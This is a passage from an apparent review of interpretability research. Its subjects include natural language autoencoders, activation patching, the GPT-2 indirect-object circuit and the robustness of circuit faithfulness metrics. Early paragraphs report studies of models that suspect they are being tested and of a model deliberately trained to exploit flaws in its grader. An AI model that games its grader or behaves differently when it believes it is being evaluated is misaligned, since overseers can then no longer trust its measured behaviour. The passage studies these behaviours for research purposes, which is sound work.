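Some of Anthropic's own measurements support this objection. The verbaliser often made false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Other measurements count against the strongest form of the objection. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hurt reconstruction only a little, so the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction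 more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activation should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one test). The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's output would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

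In another experiment, the model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt that mentions a penalty. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but calling that state a belief goes beyond the evidence.

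The same problem arises when Anthropic uses these descriptions to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned one in its output. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. That drop is expected if the method detects suspicion, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would also produce it.

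Anthropic also compared natural language autoencoders with sparse ones on a practical task. It asked AI agents to find the cause of odd behaviour in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the sparse autoencoder was trained only on generic text, while the verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed model. The verbaliser may therefore have drawn on what that model had learned in training as well as on the activations.

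Sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the new method, said that the older tools had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still used sparse features to check a description of how Claude had ignored a faulty calculator. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* has a long chapter on sparse autoencoders and their relatives, covering their successes, unstable features and doubts about identifiability. Anthropic recommends reading the new descriptions for their general themes and confirming important findings by other means, so these descriptions, too, are a source of hypotheses.

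## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: causal experiments summarised by a score

The most direct way to test a hypothesis about part of a network is to change that part and see how the output changes. A researcher can set any activation to any value, rerun the network, and repeat this thousands of times. Researchers use such experiments to find *circuits*, small parts of a network said to carry out particular behaviours. The best-studied circuit in a language model is one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild* how it completes sentences that mention two people. Other researchers have since tested the claim in enough ways to show how much such experiments can establish.

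### Two names in a sentence

A typical sentence in the study is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's preference by its *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still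 uses the task as a test bed, gives an accuracy of 79.7%, perhaps because it applies a stricter measure.)

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads* and one MLP. A head moves information from earlier words to later ones, and its attention weights determine how much it takes from each earlier word. The MLP transforms the information at each word separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the *residual stream*. Later layers read this total, and its final value determines the logits.

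### Activation patching

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which components matter. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two reference points.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome".
3. During this second run, replace the component's activation with the stored one.
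4. If the model now answers "Paris", the component is important for recalling where the landmark is.

The effect of a patch has a standard definition in statistics. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it for a component e as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the original sentence, x′ is an altered version, Mₑ(x) is the component's activation on x, and Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The first term comes from the patched run and the second from an ordinary one. If patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0, the head's score is −1.5. Statisticians call this quantity the *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through one intermediate step, or mediator. The method for calculating such effects is called *causal mediation analysis*.

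Nobody can observe this quantity directly in people. To find out how much of her lost sleep was due to a faster heartbeat, the coffee drinker would need a night on which she drank coffee but her heart beat exactly as it would have that night without coffee. In a network, a researcher can produce the equivalent of that night by running the model twice. Confounding also disappears, because the researcher sets the activation and everything else about the run starts out the same. For one component, one sentence and one altered version, the effect can be computed exactly. Difficulties begin when someone combines many of these effects into a claim about how the model works.

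### Twenty-six heads

A head can affect the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with *path patching*, which replaces what one head sends to chosen receivers while holding the other heads at their original values. They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affected them directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

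| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detects that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detects the repetition by another route |
| Previous token | 2 | Provides information the induction heads need |
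| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

The circuit has 26 heads, although Lin and Liu's *Position* mentions only 10. Each head matters only at certain word positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position.

The team tested several of these roles separately, and the experiments on the S-inhibition heads are especially convincing. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads carry two signals: where the repeated name first appeared and which name it is. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were reversed. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary". Reversing both signals changed it to −3.16, giving "John" almost as large a lead as "Mary" had originally. These swaps worked far better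 than most of those Huang and colleagues later tried on neurons.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. This controlled experiment confirmed a prediction about an intervention. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", behavior their analysis does not cover.

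### Three criteria and 87 per cent

To evaluate the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it using *mean ablation*, which replaces each head's activation with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. They left the MLPs in place. The model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out, so the circuit relies on components it does not explain.

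Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. The first criterion, *faithfulness*, requires the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

The faithfulness score comes from an intervention, but it measures how well a smaller model reproduces the average output of a larger one on a fixed kind of sentence. In that respect it resembles LIME's loss or an autoencoder's loss recovered. A cruder circuit of 13 heads, which Wang and colleagues built for comparison, had a gap of only 0.1, so it would rank higher if faithfulness were the only criterion.

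The second criterion is *completeness*. For every set of heads K in the circuit, removing K should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the team tried a sample. The gap was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst K by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The cruder circuit did badly on this search too, although the random sets had already shown it to be incomplete.

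The third criterion, *minimality*, requires that for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K of heads such that removing v as well as K noticeably changes the circuit's performance. All 26 heads passed, but removing some of them changed performance by little more than 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues openly reported that their circuit failed the hardest tests. The 87% is easier to remember than the 3.09, but only the 3.09 is evidence that the circuit and the model can behave differently under intervention.

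### Several sufficient pathways

Backup name movers are one reason completeness is hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little, had taken over. The team suspected this was due to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test the idea.

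*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term *overdetermination* for a behaviour with several causal pathways, each sufficient to produce it. Suppose heads A and B both copy "Mary", and either one is enough to produce the right answer, just as snow in either of two patches was enough for the classifier to answer "wolf". Knocking out one head changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who patches one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who keeps one head and removes the other will find that either head alone is a perfectly faithful circuit.

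Each experiment correctly measures the effect of the change it made, so these results are not due to confounding. But which heads produce the answer depends on the effects of many possible changes, and no single experiment can measure them all. Here, knocking out both heads together would reveal the truth. In a real model, the number of combinations doubles with every extra head, so a researcher has to decide which to try.

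The ambiguity is also unusual because all the weights are available and nobody disputes what the network computes. Several simplified accounts of the computation may reproduce the same behaviour, and it remains unclear which should count as the explanation. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes this overdetermination from the underspecification that affects attribution and probing. Restricting the kinds of explanation one will accept helps with underspecification, while overdetermination requires more varied and better-targeted interventions.

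### A patch that wakes a dormant path

Interventions can also create the mechanism they seem to find. Researchers often want to know which direction in a component's activations carries a piece of information. One method, *distributed alignment search*, trains a direction v so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. The patched activation is

h_patched = h + (p′ − p)v

where h is the activation in the current run, v has length 1, and p and p′ are the projections onto v of the activations in the current run and the other run.

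Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The table shows what happens when we run it on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
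| x = 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5. But in normal use, all the information travels through h₃, h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is always zero. The diagonal patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which opens a path the network otherwise never uses.

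Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. The eighth layer's MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how far the logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

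| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| One trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same kind of correction to that direction | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the output, most of the effect disappeared. Removing that part should make little difference if the model really uses the direction. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, and further experiments supported it. So patching can find a real mechanism, but a successful patch alone does not show that it has found one.

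Whether this is an illusion depends partly on how the term is defined. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the suspicious direction the faithful one, but they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The researchers who developed distributed alignment search answered that their explanations still allow people to predict and control the model, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That defence is enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model works without intervention.

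### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% depends on decisions that look like technical details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two removed components in the same way. They then varied the method on the indirect-object circuit.

Where Wang and colleagues had knocked out whole heads, Miller and colleagues cut edges, the individual connections between components, and faithfulness rose substantially. Faithfulness fell when they replaced activations with those from one altered sentence rather than an average over many, and when they knocked out heads at every word instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which cut edges at specific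 words, had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and those percentages average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Averaging the percentages instead gives much higher scores on the real circuit, and a few single sentences score in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit can therefore match the model on average while differing from it on many individual sentences. Asiaee (2026) has since proposed confidence intervals for averages of this kind in *Certified Interventional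 Fidelity*.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of ablation partly defines the task. If a researcher sets activations outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to include whatever determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. In causal inference terms, the two methods have different estimands, so it is unsurprising that they give different numbers.

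Miller and colleagues supported this with tiny networks whose weights came directly from a short computer program, so the correct circuit was known. Three automatic methods had appeared to miss part of it. The reference answer listed the edges needed when activations are set to zero, but the methods replaced activations with those from altered inputs, which preserves some information that is constant across inputs. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation for both and applied all three methods to edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly. The apparent failures, at least in networks this small, came from differences in how the circuit was defined and tested.

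### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into formal statistical tests. They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The four discovered circuits were the indirect-object circuit and circuits for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting the next variable name in a program's documentation (docstring), and completing a span of years with a later year (greater-than).

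The *equivalence* test requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. The *independence* test knocks out the circuit and checks that the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The *minimality* test compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing irrelevant edges added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
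|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| Indirect object | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

These tests are strict, and the first is also a little odd. A circuit fails it by being very slightly worse than the model on every sentence, but passes if it is far too confident on half of them and not nearly confident enough on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

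Shi and colleagues found that about 20% of the circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The circuit's failure on minimality does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than edges and could choose a different set K for each head.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, which served as a null model. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model, so it was not an arbitrary collection of heads. The comparison was less clear when they removed circuits instead of keeping them. When they substituted activations from altered sentences, replacing the whole model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, so the damage from a knockout is a poor measure of a circuit's quality by itself.

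### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

All of these studies evaluate one proposed circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues instead asked how many circuits would pass such an evaluation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. These can describe quite different procedures. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

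As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one interpretation. Any two different sub-networks count as different explanations, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a unit that has very little effect. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one answer.

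Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks and that the problem might shrink in larger models, but they ask anyone who expects it to shrink to show why. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is less reassuring for interpretability, because a claim that particular heads store the position of a name is supposed to be about those heads. If another set of heads would do equally well, a developer who edits the first set may not change the behaviour.

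### Flexible maps and random networks

A researcher can also work in the opposite direction, by writing down an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. The theory behind this is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if there is a map between their internal states such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

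The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. An algorithm for the two-name task might have a variable for the position of the repeated name. The researcher replaces its value with the one from another sentence, makes the matching swap in the network's activations, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 different places where one or the other fitted with 100% accuracy.

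The result depends heavily on which maps a researcher allows. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in the activations, as distributed alignment search does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. They proved that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so no information is lost. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm itself and translate the result back into activations.

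They confirmed this with language models from the Pythia family. On the two-name task, their maps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Hewitt and Liang had found the same weakness in probes, where a large classifier could memorise arbitrary tags. The weakness is more surprising here because the accuracy comes from interventions on the network.

Sutter and colleagues say the problem does not arise with linear maps. But then the conclusion depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some information is not stored that way. Another of their results may offer a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy. The complexity of the map needed, compared with that for a random network, might be a better indicator of what a model has learned than the accuracy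 is. However, nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

### One hundred resamples

If several circuits can explain a behaviour, small changes in the data are likely to lead researchers from one to another. In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated a circuit as a statistical estimate computed from a sample of sentences, and measured how much it varied when the data changed.

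They began with the exact effect of single edges in GPT-2 small. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across sentences was about half the average effect. Exact calculation requires two runs of the model for every edge and sentence, so most researchers use a faster approximation called *edge attribution patching*:

effect ≈ (slope of the output measure with respect to the activation) × (change in the activation)

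With this approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

This variation alone need not make the average unreliable. A drug's effect also varies between patients, and a large trial can still estimate the average well. With 100 sentences, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if it equals the mean. But a program then keeps the edges with the highest scores and discards the rest, so a tiny change in score can move an edge near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

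To compare circuits, the researchers used the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(E₁, E₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Suppose one circuit has edges a, b, c and d, and another has b, c, d and e. They share three of the five distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is J = 3/5 = 0.6, even though each circuit contains three quarters of the other's edges. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

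The study covered three tasks: the two-name task, greater-than, and choosing a verb that agrees in number with its subject. The models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions. For each combination of task and model, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original sentences and repeated the whole circuit search on each sample. They also tried new sentences from the same generator and paraphrases of the originals. *Circuit error* is the share of sentences on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

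| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sentences from the generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased sentences | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling, and the average is well below that. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

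Resampling the old sentences disturbed the circuits more than using new ones did. On average, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original sentences, so each search had less information to work with. The error rates are also hard to compare across rows because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task. That task's circuits had errors of around 0.75 in the instruction-following Llama model, so leaving it out probably lowered the average in the last row.

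Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could have an even larger effect. In the instruction-following model, two searches on the greater-than task differed in how they combined scores across sentences and in what they substituted for the original activations. One search returned 10 edges with an error of 0.20, and the other returned 28 edges with an error of 0.19. The two circuits would rank almost equally by error, but they had only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

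The researchers distinguish this instability from the multiplicity found in the toy networks, although the two look similar. *Non-identifiability* means that even unlimited data would not determine one circuit. Instability may have the same cause, or it may come from small samples and crude approximations, which better methods could improve. Some of the circuits were also poor. On the two-name task, those found in the instruction-following model gave a different answer from the model on about 70% of sentences or more, so it is unsurprising that different searches return different wrong circuits.

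The study tested automatic searches based on edge attribution patching. It did not repeat the original investigation of GPT-2, in which Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by hand and checked the roles of several heads with separate experiments. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a few indispensable edges and many marginal ones would look unstable even if the important edges appeared every time. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Weighting each edge by its effect would show whether the resampled circuits share the same important edges.

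## Circuit researchers between natural science and benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran careful causal experiments on GPT-2, then summed up the circuit by giving its performance as a percentage of the full model's. That habit may come from machine learning, but it could also come from simply wanting to know how well something works. The Circuits programme is the best group for telling these explanations apart because it openly set machine learning's standards aside. It began at OpenAI with image classifiers, took biology as its model, and accepted close study of single neurons as evidence.

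### Neurons studied like cells

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared their work to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* was a book of drawings, and they pointed out that "the discovery of cells was a qualitative research result". They spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that labels ImageNet photographs. They claimed that the basic units of neural networks in general are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

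Olah and colleagues modelled their claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim could be worth stating even if it turned out to be just as wrong.

The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves.

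| Argument | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image to make the neuron as active as possible, and got curves |
| Dataset examples | Looked at the ImageNet photographs that activated it most |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds |
| Joint tuning | Rotated a photograph until the neuron went quiet and the next one became active |
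| Implementation | Read a method of detecting curves from the incoming weights |
| Use | Checked that later neurons used the output to detect circles, spirals and similar shapes |
| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals |

None of these is a score on held-out data. Three involve changing the input and observing how the neuron responds. The handwritten circuit is a demanding test because someone who had misunderstood the mechanism would be unlikely to write weights that worked. The trained network's weights were also surprisingly easy to interpret. In the 5 × 5 grid that connects an early curve neuron to a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve.

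The evidence on how common such neurons are is much weaker. Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or sometimes a combination of neurons, is understandable, but they gave no count. They had also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They claimed that different networks form similar features, but admitted that their evidence, curve neurons seen in several other image networks, was anecdotal. Well-chosen examples can prove that something exists, but estimating how often it occurs takes a random sample, like the 300 neurons that Huang and colleagues later drew from GPT-2 XL.

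### Where the standards came from

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers with a deep learning background tended to want an "interpretability benchmark", while those from human-computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. They proposed natural science as a third model, in which researchers make claims about a particular network that an experiment could refute. In a forum post about the essay, Evan Hubinger recalled Olah's belief that machine learning as a whole should be more like the natural sciences and seek understanding first. These accounts are good evidence that people at the time saw machine learning's standards as something to resist. They are weaker evidence about why other researchers wanted benchmarks, because they come from those researchers' critics.

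Circuit researchers acknowledge the influence of neuroscience on their work. Olah and colleagues describe several of their methods as classics of visual neuroscience and say their evidence seems to meet that field's standards. They also thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell for criticism in 2019 that changed how they worked, particularly by showing them the importance of studying families of neurons.

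Borrowing methods from neuroscience was risky, however. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied them to a simulated microprocessor running three video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong*. A transistor does a simple electrical job that isn't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who drew the obvious conclusion that these were *Donkey Kong* transistors would have been wrong, even though the experiment was causal and its result was correct.

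Circuit researchers also borrowed from software engineering. Elhage and colleagues (2021, quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) compared their work on language models to the way a programmer "might try to reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. By this standard, an explanation should be a program someone could run. The handwritten curve circuit comes close, and Olah and colleagues called it a "cleanroom reimplementation", the programmers' term for rebuilding software without copying its code.

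Academics who studied language took many of their questions from linguistics. Linguists test a rule with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used subject-verb agreement to test whether neural networks had learned grammar. The original and altered sentences in activation patching resemble these pairs, but that alone doesn't show where the idea came from. Activation patching has a clearer connection to statistics, because Jesse Vig and colleagues explicitly applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias in language models in 2020, two years before the study of GPT-2's two-name circuit.

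### A community with its own venues

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the Circuits researchers and their successors formed an interpretability community parallel to the one in natural language processing, which had held the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018. The paper distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrowest technical sense requires a causal claim about a model, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also mean the cultural movement that grew up around the newer community, or the whole field of interpretability, now that many in the older community have adopted it. The causal definition includes Vig's work on gender bias, although it came from the older community, and excludes a description of a neuron based only on the text that activates it.

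The two communities also published in different places. *Zoom In* appeared in *Distill*, an online journal, in a series of short invited articles and critical commentary. Later work appeared on Anthropic's website and on forums such as LessWrong, and Bereska and Gavves found in 2024 that the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered across blogs and lists. More recently, in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a new tool for reading a model's activations, under a notice that readers should treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. *Distill*'s open format and these informal notes let researchers share a puzzling observation without having to outperform earlier results. They also make it easier to overlook earlier work, because no reviewer is required to ask for a comparison with it.

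By 2026 the separation had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Saphra co-wrote, says that scattered communities in language and vision have increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". Its chart of the field uses different colours for formally published and non-peer-reviewed work.

### Could anyone prove it wrong?

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made a sharp early criticism of interpretability research in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). Using saliency maps and studies of single neurons as case studies, they argued that the field relied too much on intuition, which had sometimes produced an illusion of progress. They wanted researchers to start from intuitions and turn them into hypotheses that could be proven false.

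They had already tested one such intuition, that neurons responding selectively to one class of image must be important. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), they trained networks with a penalty that discouraged this selectivity. One network lost more than half of its selectivity with no effect on test accuracy, and another's accuracy rose by more than 2%. So networks don't need highly selective neurons to perform well, but a network trained without the penalty might still use the ones it has. These critics of intuition had judged a neuron's importance by its contribution to test accuracy, as a machine learning researcher would.

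The charge of unfalsifiability applies to some parts of the Circuits programme more than others. Anyone can test the claim that a neuron detects curves of a certain orientation by drawing such curves, and if the neuron stays inactive, the claim is wrong. Olah and colleagues had also said that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The claim that features are the basic units of a network is much harder to refute. If a neuron makes no sense, the real feature may be a combination of neurons, and if that combination makes no sense either, a better method might find another.

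Olah and colleagues had some evidence for this explanation of confusing neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this happens because it saves neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. This specific claim about one network is testable, and it supports the general explanation without making that explanation any easier to refute.

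Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of the field. They call interpretability a "strange science" because it applies the methods of natural science to artificial, mathematical objects in which every number can be inspected. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate activations it implies also match the model's, layer by layer, over some range of inputs.

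The 87% figure for the two-name circuit measures only behaviour, so the new standard is stricter. But the new standard still depends on a numerical match, and a method can reconstruct activations well from the wrong parts, as sparse autoencoders have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has one ideal explanation for researchers to find. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Méloux and colleagues that thousands of interpretations fitted the activations of the tiny XOR network.

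### Counting values and anecdotes

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences line by line and identified 59 values. The most common justifications for the work were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. Understanding was not among the leading values, which fits the complaint that machine learning neglects it. The sample covers influential papers of all kinds, so it describes the field in which interpretability developed but doesn't show how that field's values affected interpretability.

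Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences over seven years. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few pictures that looked right, and one in five tested explanations on users. Machine learning probably did not simply impose its standards on interpretability, since reviewers at its own conferences accepted so many papers without a score.

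The later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found more papers that proposed a new method than papers that claimed to test faithfulness. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, so they can't establish a trend. They do suggest that interpretability researchers adopted machine learning's preference for new methods more fully than its requirement of a common test, probably because nobody had a list of correct explanations to test against.

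### A leaderboard for circuits

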